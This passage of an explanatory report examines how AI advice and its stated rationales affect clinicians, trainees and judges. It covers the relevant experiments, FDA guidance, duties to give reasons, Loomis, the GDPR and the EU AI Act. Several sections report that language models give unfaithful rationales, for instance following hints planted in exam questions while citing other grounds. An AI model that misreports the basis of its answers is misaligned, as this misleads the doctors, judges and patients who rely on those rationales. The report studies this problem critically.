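There is stronger evidence that people keep an AI's wrong answers. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. Participants first learned and practised a simple rule, such as that a majority of dark cells means disease. A simulated AI then gave them advice without reasons, which was correct for most images but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

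In one experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35% of these images, while those working alone misclassified 6%. After the AI was removed, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the second. In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate barely fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Most participants in both experiments said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

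The researchers also showed people new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which could not be classified by the rule. People who had used the AI were more likely to classify these images in the direction of its errors. This suggests that they had picked up a general tendency from the AI, though Vicente and Matute also consider the possibility that some people needed time to start examining the images carefully again.

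These experiments show that a few dozen examples can override a rule that people already know and can apply almost perfectly. The participants had learned from wrong advice, however, so the experiments do not show that correct advice can teach a false reason. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings about AI errors reduced the carry-over from wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

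### Trainees who later worked alone

Correct answers can teach people a lot even without reasons. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees learning to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. The AI outlined a nodule, a small growth in the lung, and estimated the probability of cancer. In most conditions with the AI, it also listed measurements such as the nodule's volume and density. It was correct on 25 of the 30 scans the trainees judged.

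In the second experiment, one group of trainees had the AI's help with the first 15 scans and then worked alone on the remaining 15. The group's accuracy on those last 15 was 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI. Another group saw the AI only during a workshop on ten earlier cases, where it showed the outline and the probability but no measurements. That group then scored 82.4% on the same 15 scans.

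He and colleagues suggest that leaving out the measurements may have weakened the workshop's benefit. Their accuracy figures don't support this, since the gain was 4.7 points without the measurements and 3.2 points in the first experiment, which included them. The two gains come from different trainees and partly different scans, so they don't show that measurements are harmful either. In the buildings experiment, people also improved about as much with advice alone (13.8 points) as with correct explanations (13.7).

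This may explain why false reasons reduced people's later accuracy so little in that experiment. Each correct answer is a labelled example, and a learner who can see the case can work out what the examples have in common without paying much attention to the explanation. This would be harder when the case is a long legal file, or when the learner reads the AI's summary instead of the case.

Training with AI had a drawback for second opinions, because trainees became more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. In their first experiment, He and colleagues simulated committees of three trainees who decided by majority vote. Committees of trainees who had used the AI only in the workshop were right 73.3% of the time. They would have been right 79.7% of the time if their members had made errors independently, but members often got the same scans wrong. This shortfall of 6.4 points compares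 with 5.1 points for trainees who had never had the AI. If a false reason spread through a class in the same way, colleagues would be less likely to correct each other.

Other evidence on training is mixed. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a study of surgical stitching, trainees who had followed an AI's guidance still did better than a control group when they worked without it. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 12-month survey of 372 medical students who used AI under supervision. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported better critical thinking, but the survey relied on their own assessments. Teng and colleagues' trial of 111 medical students paired misleading explanations with wrong answers, so it can't show what effect false reasons have when the answer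 is correct.

Performance can also drop after AI use for reasons unrelated to false explanations. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading tasks. Once they lost access to it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people used an AI to help them tell true information from false, and their accuracy on new items without it declined over four weeks. To test whether false explanations cause a drop, an experiment therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same advice without them, as the buildings experiment had.

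### Experienced clinicians

Specialists can compare the AI's reasons with their own, so they should be harder to mislead than the people in the buildings experiment. Weaker students lost more on the logic puzzles, which is consistent with this. Trainees, and specialists who face an unfamiliar problem, are most likely to accept false reasons.

Experienced clinicians can absorb a model's patterns without reading any reasons for its predictions. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at a children's hospital in Toronto, regularly examined ultrasound scans of children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted how serious each case was, but it was still in a silent trial, so its predictions did not guide care. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she came to anticipate its predictions.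 Over three years, the share of these children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%.

The hospital attributes the change to her exposure to the model and regards it as an improvement. The evidence is one clinician with no comparison group, so other causes are possible. If she did learn from the model's predictions, she may have picked up the cues that produced them. Users could then learn a shortcut from a model that relied on one, even if every rationale they saw cited proper medical signs.

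There is also little research on whether clinicians lose skills. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it. That study covered 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop. Even if AI caused all of it, the doctors may have become less attentive, and the result does not suggest that they had learned a wrong reason.

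*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. When people got both explanations and feedback on outcomes, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. When they got explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse together than the better of the two alone. But feedback on correct advice only confirms that the answer was right, so it can leave a false reason uncorrected. To discover that the reason is false, a clinician has to apply it to a new case without the AI, get the answer wrong and learn that it was wrong.

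### Judges

Judges have fewer chances than clinicians to discover that they have learned a wrong reason, because they can't see how the defendants they detain would have behaved on release. A judge who repeatedly attributes high risk scores to past violence, when they are actually due to the defendants' youth, might come to overestimate how well past violence predicts reoffending and apply that belief in cases without a score. If the belief appears in a published ruling, later courts may follow it.

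This remains a hypothesis, since none of these experiments tested judges. The closest legal study, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, is a field experiment that Autor registered. It tests whether access to an AI drafting tool, with training in how to use it, changes how quickly lawyers acquire skills, but it does not vary whether the AI's reasons are true.

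## What do medical and legal rules require of a stated reason?

Most medical and legal rules about stated reasons require a reason that people can understand and check, but few require it to be the reason that produced the recommendation. There are two partial exceptions. American courts can reject a government agency's reason as contrived, and European data protection law gives people a right to know how an automated system actually used their data. Neither exception covers most of the advice that clinicians and judges get from AI.

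### Reviewing the basis of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that, unlike the Act, is not binding. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one from January 6 that the agency had issued without seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of public comment unusual for changes of that size.

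Software qualifies for the exemption if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

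The first condition excludes every X-ray tool in this report, no matter how good its heat maps are. The fourth condition therefore matters mainly for risk scores and for language models that work from a patient's written records.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, users and inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease identifies the practice guidelines it applies and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. If the program works by matching those criteria, a doctor who checks its stated rationale is also checking how it produced the list.

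Suppose a language model recommends a drug for a patient whose referral letter mentions that a colleague favours that drug. The model accurately cites the patient's blood tests and a guideline, and the drug is suitable. But the model would have recommended whichever drug the letter named, much as commercial models followed the hints that Afolabi and colleagues planted in exam questions. The doctor checks the blood tests and the guideline and has good grounds to prescribe the drug, but has not reviewed what the model based its recommendation on.

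This software meets the fourth condition if "basis" in the Act means the medical evidence for the recommendation. The doctor has also exercised independent judgement, which is the purpose of the condition. But if "basis" means what the software relied on, an unfaithful rationale can't satisfy the condition, and the audits described earlier suggest that many language models would fail.

The guidance partly supports both readings. The agency wants developers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation, and says it helps doctors to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Both points favour the stricter reading. But much of what it recommends is general documentation, and the only test of this condition it suggests is usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand a rationale but not whether the rationale is faithful. A developer could probably follow the recommendations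 in good faith without discovering that its software's rationales were unfaithful.

The guidance does address irrelevant inputs that a developer declares. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program also uses genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction, the agency will regulate it as a device. The guidance does not address an irrelevant cue inside a permitted input, such as the colleague's preference in the referral letter.

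Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its basis. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this point from the third condition to the fourth in January but still has not defined "time-critical". The FDA recognises that a rationale is little protection if nobody has time to check it. But participants in the experiments described earlier followed wrong advice without facing an emergency, so lack of time is not the only obstacle.

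Software that fails a condition can still reach clinics, but the FDA oversees it as a device. The agency can then examine the software's safety and effectiveness, which may protect patients better than a review of its rationale.

### Consent and negligence

Informed consent rules concern what patients know about their treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. Many US states have a similar rule. A doctor can explain the risks of an operation without knowing why an AI system recommended it.

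The software's stated reason matters more if the doctor repeats it to the patient. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the software recommends surgery because of the size of a growth, when the size had no effect on the recommendation. The patient then has a false belief about why the software recommended surgery, and may have agreed to it partly because of that belief. It is unclear whether a court would consider the belief important enough to undermine consent.

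In a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the expected standard of care and that this caused harm. If the advice was right and the treatment went well, there is usually no harm to claim for, even if the rationale was unfaithful. An unfaithful rationale is more likely to matter in court when the advice was wrong. The doctor can argue that a careful colleague would also have found the rationale convincing. The rationale can also mislead the patient's lawyers about what went wrong. For example, they might focus on the blood tests when the fault lay in how the model used the referral letter.

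### The duty to give reasons for a judgment

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights treats a reasoned judgment as part of that guarantee, although the article does not mention reasons. Judges must address the arguments that could decide the case, but they don't have to answer every point. In some cases, an appeal court can simply adopt the lower court's reasons.

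Lawyers distinguish between a formal and a substantive duty to give reasons. A formal duty requires a judgment to contain reasons, whether or not those reasons are correct. A substantive duty requires fuller and sounder reasoning. The Convention imposes a formal duty, while Brazil and Mexico impose a substantive one.

For example, a tenant argues that an eviction is invalid because the landlord gave notice too late. The court breaches the formal duty if it ignores this argument, but not if it answers the argument and misreads the statute. The tenant then has to challenge the mistake in an ordinary appeal. Under a substantive duty, the misreading could itself make the reasons inadequate.

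Neither duty requires the stated reasons to be the ones that led to the decision. In the two land disputes described earlier, the judges issued the same ruling with the same text, but the point about the deed influenced only one of them. Both judges complied because their judgments gave legally sound reasons. No general rule requires judges to disclose what actually persuaded them, and scholars disagree about whether one should.

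An unfaithful reason can still serve some of the purposes of the duty to give reasons. It can help the losing party understand the legal case for the ruling and decide whether to appeal. It does less to prevent arbitrary decisions, because a judge who decides first and gets the reasons from an AI assistant may never find out that the decision was hard to justify.

### Making judges disclose how they used AI

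Legal scholars have considered a stricter duty for judges who use AI. Judges would have to name the system, say at what stage they used it, identify the passages it wrote and explain how they checked them. They would also have to say whether it changed their initial view of the case. UNESCO's guidelines for courts already call for judges to mark AI-generated text, for example with quotation marks.

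This would require a faithful account of the judge's own decision, which goes beyond the duty under the Convention. But judges could give that account only if they knew what influenced them, and the bail research described earlier suggests that they may not. Even an honest judge can't disclose that the assistant changed the outcome without knowing that it did.

The stricter duty would also require judges to explain how the system works in general and, where necessary, why it produced a particular output. Few judges have the training for this. They would probably have to rely on explanation methods like LIME and SHAP, which can be misleading. A judge acting in good faith could then copy an unfaithful explanation into a judgment and give that explanation the authority of the court.

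The disclosures also have practical drawbacks. Writing and checking them would take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save, and long technical passages could make judgments harder to follow. Responsibility for a faulty system could shift from the company that built it to the judge who has to justify using it. More reasons also give the losing party more to dispute, and in Brazil and Mexico parties often appeal over the reasoning alone. Lord Mansfield, an 18th-century English chief justice, is said to have advised against giving reasons because the judgment would probably be right but the reasons would certainly be wrong.

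These objections are stronger against the technical explanations than against simple disclosure, because a judge can report which paragraphs a language model drafted without understanding how the model works.

The EU's AI Act has a narrower disclosure rule. Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone has editorial responsibility for it. This exception probably covers a judge who reads and signs an AI-written draft.

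### Right results and wrong reasons in American appeals

In American law, whether a correct result can stand despite a wrong reason depends on who made the decision. An appeals court can generally affirm a trial judge's correct result on other grounds. But if a federal agency gives a wrong reason, a court generally can't save the decision by supplying a better one. The US Supreme Court explained both rules in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943).

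Managers of a utility holding company bought its shares while its reorganisation plan was pending before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC refused to let them profit from those shares. It based its order on earlier court decisions about what managers owe to shareholders, but the Supreme Court found that they did not support the order. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it issued the order, and sent the case back.

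The SEC then reached the same result for the managers, this time relying on its own experience and the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. The agency had to adopt the reason itself before the courts would accept it.

The two rules differ because different bodies have the power to decide. An appeals court can answer a question of law itself, so sending a case back only for the trial judge to reach the same result would be wasteful. But Congress gave certain policy choices to the SEC, and a court that supplied its own reason for such a choice would be taking over the agency's job.

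Suppose an AI assistant drafts the reasons for a trial judge's decision and a federal agency's. If the judge dismisses a lawsuit because the assistant miscalculated a filing deadline, the appeals court can still affirm if the lawsuit also fails on another point of law. If the agency refuses someone disability benefits because the assistant misread a medical report, a court would normally send the case back for the agency to look at the evidence again, even though other evidence might also justify a refusal.

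*Chenery* prevents an agency's lawyers from later replacing its reason with a better one, but it does not ensure that the original reason was the real one, and courts seldom investigate whether it was. They did so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), after the commerce secretary said that the census needed a citizenship question to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court accepted that the secretary could lawfully add such a question, but it sent the decision back because the record showed that the stated reason was contrived.

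That ruling required something close to a faithful reason, even though the decision itself could have been lawful. But the officials involved had left a long record of what they were trying to do. To show that an AI-written reason was contrived, a court might need different evidence, such as a counterfactual test of the system. The rule also applies to agencies, not to doctors or judges.

### How a wrong reason spreads through precedent

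In common-law countries such as the United States and England, the reasoning a court needs to reach its result can bind lower courts in later cases. A wrong reason can therefore cause wrong results in those cases, even if the first result was right.

Suppose a customer slips on spilled milk and sues the shop. Staff had known about the spill for an hour and hadn't cleaned it up, so the shop should pay. An appeals court rules for the customer but adopts an AI-drafted reason that shops are liable for any spill on their floors. In the next case, a customer slips seconds after another customer drops a bottle. A lower court that follows the stated rule will make the shop pay, although the staff had no chance to clean up.

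As with the lessons that trainees learn from AI, the reason here needs to be correct but doesn't need to be faithful. If the AI assistant had drafted the correct rule, that staff must clean up spills they know about, later courts could safely apply it even if the rule had played no part in the first decision.

The legal system has some ways to stop this. Trial court rulings can persuade later courts but usually don't bind them, and higher courts can correct a rule that is too broad. If the losing shop appeals, a higher court can affirm the result for a better reason, which later courts then follow. But the customer has no reason to appeal, and the shop may expect to lose anyway. If neither side appeals, the wrong reason stays in the published ruling.

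*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) describes an opinion that Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew in July 2025. The opinion misdescribed rulings, contained fabricated quotations and cited a case that apparently did not exist. Anyone could find these errors by looking up the citations. The rule about spills would be harder to catch if the draft cited only real cases and slightly stretched their meaning.

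AI tools could also help a wrong reason spread. If JudgeGPT looked up a ruling that contained one, it could pass the reason on to judges in Pakistan who would not otherwise have seen that ruling.

### *State v. Loomis* and secret methods

Courts sometimes let a judge consider advice whose basis neither the judge nor the defendant can examine. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did so for the risk assessment tool COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing a COMPAS report that classified him as high risk. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), Loomis argued that defendants could not challenge the accuracy of such reports because the developer treated its method as a trade secret.

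Loomis could check the answers that went into the score but not how the tool weighed them. Outside researchers and the developer disagree about that weighting. The court unanimously allowed judges to consider the scores, with restrictions. Reports containing a score must carry warnings, including one about the undisclosed weights. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

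The court found no violation of Loomis's rights because the sentencing judge had also relied on other, independent factors, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. But a score can influence a sentence even when other factors are enough to justify that sentence. Suppose the other factors would justify any sentence between four and seven years. A high score could lead the judge to choose six years instead of five, and the written reasons would still support the result without the score. Tests that remove one finding from a medical question have the same problem.

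*Loomis* therefore requires a warning that there is no intelligible account of how the tool weighed its factors, and it requires judges to explain their reasoning apart from the score. It does not require that account or a faithful rationale for the score.

### The European right to know how a system used personal data

European law treats trade secrets differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

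A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had calculated her score, it said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score.

A Vienna court then had to decide what the firm must disclose, and it appointed an expert. The disclosures the expert proposed included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, along with scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. CK could use those scores to check whether the firm's explanation was accurate, so the expert was in effect proposing a test of faithfulness.

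According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, and a counterfactual test provides that information. The Court did not require the firm to disclose the formula in every case, and handing over an algorithm is not enough because most people could not understand it.

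This standard requires an explanation to be faithful and understandable. A convincing list of factors would not comply if those factors had no effect on the score. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see. The court or regulator can therefore compare the explanation with the real method, which the ruling in *Loomis* did not guarantee.

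The right's main limit is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It normally doesn't apply when a doctor considers an AI diagnosis and makes the final decision, or when a judge considers a risk score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the right might also apply when a hospital or court routinely follows its software. The GDPR does not apply to criminal proceedings, which fall under a separate directive.

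### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act covers decisions people make with AI's help. Under Article 86, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask whoever used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

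The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems that help judges research the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts, though it is unclear whether a tool that only searches precedents counts. Annex III also covers systems for emergency patient triage, but most medical AI is high-risk under a different part of the Act, which covers products such as medical devices. A patient whose doctor used the pneumonia tool from the hospital example would therefore probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

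The application dates are complicated because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the rules on which Article 86 depends.

| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR right to information about automated decisions | May 25, 2018 |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for systems in Annex III, such as those for courts | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
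| Deadline for high-risk systems already in use by public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date, which is correct for the article itself. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. People will probably have little use for the right before then. If a court adopted its system before that date and has not significantly changed it, they may have to wait until 2030.

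Article 86 requires a faithful account of the role the AI system played. A court would not be giving a meaningful explanation if it described a risk score as background when the score had determined the outcome. It is less clear whether the court would also have to explain what the score was based on. Some scholars think the right to an explanation extends to the system's data and type of algorithm, but the article mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A judge could perhaps comply by accurately reporting how much weight a score had, without knowing what produced it.

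*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2017 argument by Edwards and Veale that an accurate account of what influenced a decision is not a meaningful explanation if the person affected can't use it to contest or correct the decision. Suppose a young defendant learns that age accounts for most of a high risk score. The defendant can't dispute the age, but can argue that youth is a reason for leniency. If the court had attributed the score to past violence, the defendant might have spent the appeal disputing old convictions that barely affected the score.

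## Is a wrong reason a harm if the answer is right?

A wrong reason often does no harm in a single case if the answer is right. The hospital patient with pneumonia gets the right treatment whether the tool relied on the lung or on the scanner's text mark. Any harm occurs in later cases or to people who act on the reason itself, and it depends on what was wrong with the reason.

An unsound basis makes later answers unreliable, because the text mark the AI relies on can disappear while the disease remains. If the basis is sound but the AI reports it falsely, the answers are no less reliable, but people are misinformed about where they came from. An argument that excuses one of these faults may not excuse the other.

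### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients had good reason to take both drugs because there was evidence that they helped. By the same argument, a hospital should choose the diagnostic tool that is most accurate in tests, even if nobody can explain its answers. If it picks a less accurate tool because the reasoning is easier to follow, some patients will have a diagnosis missed as a result.

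Explanations deserve more trust in structural engineering than in medicine, because engineers know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a plausible idea of why they should work. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

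The argument also covers the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. Its prediction was right for patients who would get the usual intensive care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go home. On this view, hospitals should test a tool for the exact decision it will inform and use it only for that decision.

Bjerring and Busch draw a stronger conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that if AI systems become more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the AI's. They expect this duty to apply even though such systems will often be black boxes.

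Accuracy is harder to establish in law, where there is often no agreed answer to test against. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) avoided this problem by hiding a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated and asking readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and large language models 88% of the time. A judge deciding what the parties would have agreed to has good reason to take a model's prediction seriously, whatever rationale the model gives.

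### People's accounts of their own choices

Demanding faithful reasons from AI may also hold it to a standard that people don't meet. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

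In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. When asked to explain their answers, the students said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent" or "I like the Tide box". They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall them.

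When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But their answers didn't match the actual influence well. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the pairs could have affected. When language models acknowledge a hint only after being asked, as in Mehta's tests, their answers may be no more accurate about what influenced them.

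Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by picking a cause that seems plausible, much as an observer would. On this theory, even accurate explanations are guesses, and they are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

The experiments don't show how often people get their reasons wrong, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In the detergent experiment, about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it even without the word pairs, so many of their explanations could have been right. Critics later objected to some of the statistical tests, and one reanalysis found evidence that people did have access to their reasons. Almost 30 years later, *How something can be said about Telling More Than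 We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the article's legacy "mixed", because it was famous but no research programme was continuing its work.

### Parole rulings and meal breaks

Judges, like shoppers, may be influenced by irrelevant factors, despite their training and duty to decide on proper grounds. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on two Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings favouring the prisoner fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The paper suggests that tired judges fall back on the easier option of leaving things as they are.

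Judges and other board members who answered a survey did not know about this pattern. The severity of the crime had no clear effect on the rulings in these data, though people involved in the hearings expected it to matter.

The finding became famous, but Weinshall-Margel and Shapard questioned it in a letter published the same year. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

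Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a perfectly rational judge could produce a similar pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge has five minutes left before a break and won't start a case that looks too long. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, the favourable share of those that fit would be

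(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The share falls from 36% to 13% even though the time of day has no effect on any ruling. The explanation requires the judge to guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details of a case in advance, but the thickness of the file might be enough for such a guess.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. This time the share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to around 30%. The decline did not seem to depend on whether a lawyer was present, and the researchers found little sign that the main cause was how judges planned their sessions. The order of cases therefore probably affects rulings, but by much less than the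 2011 figures suggest, and nobody has established why.

If so, a judge's decision can depend on something legally irrelevant that the judge doesn't know about. A court that rejects an AI tool because it uses shortcuts may leave the decision to a person who also uses shortcuts.

### Reasons that justify a ruling

Many legal philosophers would say that a judge's reasons were never meant to report what caused the decision. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, traces this view in modern legal theory to a 1961 book by Richard Wasserstrom. Wasserstrom distinguished "discovery", how a judge reaches a decision, from "justification", how the judge publicly defends it. He used the distinction to settle a dispute between formalists, who described judging as the application of rules, and realists, who emphasised hunches and politics. The formalists were studying justification,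 and the realists were studying discovery. Wasserstrom thought that legal theory should study justification.

In an example from Silveira, John's wife invites him to a party, and he decides to stay home because he feels lazy. He tells her that they are short of money and would have to pay a babysitter. That may be true and an excellent reason to stay home, even though he decided out of laziness. Joseph Raz, another philosopher Silveira discusses, held that what matters is whether people do what the reasons require, even if they do it by chance.

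Suppose an AI assistant recommends a ruling and drafts the reasons for it. The judge checks them, finds them sound and adopts them as the court's reasons. They then justify the ruling, whatever went on inside the assistant. The judgment contains no false report, because it isn't meant to describe how anyone arrived at the result. This also fits the duty to give reasons under the European Convention, which does not require judges to disclose what persuaded them.

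The argument applies to what a court tells the public. It is less convincing for what the assistant tells the judge. The judge may read "there was a violation because of Article 8" to mean that the assistant's answer depended on Article 8, and use that to decide how far to trust the answer.

### Where tested accuracy stops

Aspirin acts on human chemistry, which is much the same in every hospital, but a pneumonia tool's accuracy can depend on the make of the scanner. A test is therefore evidence of the tool's accuracy only under similar conditions. Defenders of accuracy accept this and want developers to state each tool's approved uses, test it in varied settings and check it again as conditions change.

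Such testing would answer most of the objection, but the people who design the tests have to guess which changes matter. If they know that a tool reads the text mark, they will try it on images without one. In the asthma case, accuracy on past patients did not reveal the problem, and people found it only because they could read the rule.

The contract experiment has a similar limit. The language models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the contract's wording. A court can't tell from a prediction whether it came from those expectations or from the wording.

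Suppose a model is right about 98% of ordinary terms and 60% of unusual ones. If one dispute in ten concerns an unusual term, its overall accuracy is 94%, but if half do, it is 79%. Disputes that reach court could well involve more unusual terms than contracts in general. A judge should expect less than 88% accuracy on unusual terms, but the models outperformed every group of human readers on them, so the lower accuracy is no reason to prefer an unaided guess.

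These objections apply when a tool's answer rests on an unsound basis. If a tool relies on the shadow in the lung but its heat map marks the shoulder, the heat map's error does not make the tool's accuracy more fragile.

### A drug makes no claim about itself

A doctor who knows that lithium's mechanism is uncertain can rely on the trials and watch the patient. Unlike lithium, an AI system that displays an unfaithful rationale gives the doctor a false account of how it works, and the doctor may use that account to decide whether to trust a particular recommendation.

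The old breast cancer operation is a closer comparison than lithium. Surgeons found their theory convincing, so they kept operating without good evidence that removing more tissue helped. This history is a reason not to insist on explanations, and an equally good reason not to display convincing ones that nobody has checked. If accuracy is what matters, a tool could give its recommendation and tested error rate without a rationale.

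A defender of accuracy could reply that hospitals should test the tool, rationale and doctor together, and keep the rationale if patients do better when doctors see it, even if it is unfaithful. This position is consistent, and some of the experiments on explanations support it when the AI is mostly right. But the benefit can become a loss when accuracy falls, as the error model showed, and a doctor who repeats an unfaithful rationale to a patient is still telling them something false.

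The comparison with human reasoning doesn't make false reports harmless either. The shoppers lost nothing by favouring the stockings on the right, because all four pairs were the same. If the pair on the left had been better, the same habit would have led them to choose a worse pair, and their explanations would not have revealed the problem. Researchers who found that the order of cases might affect parole treated this as a fault to correct, and Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges.

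Such faults are also easier to find in software. Researchers can give a model the same case thousands of times and change only one detail, whereas nobody can put the same prisoner before the same judge twice, with no memory of the first hearing, and change only the time of day. Asking more of AI than of judges is therefore not necessarily a double standard, because researchers can check whether the AI complies.

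### What a judge's approval adds

A judge's approval is evidence that a reason is good only if the judge would have rejected a bad one. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 judgments, of which 100 contain a bad legal reason, and the judge signs 98% of the other 900. If the judge signs 80% of the bad drafts, 80 of the 962 signed judgments contain a bad reason, or 8.3%, barely better than the 10% before review. If the judge signs only 10% of the bad drafts, the share falls to 1.1%.

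No study described here measures this rate for judges. The nearest evidence comes from radiologists, who agreed with GPT-4's correct diagnoses about as often when its step-by-step explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

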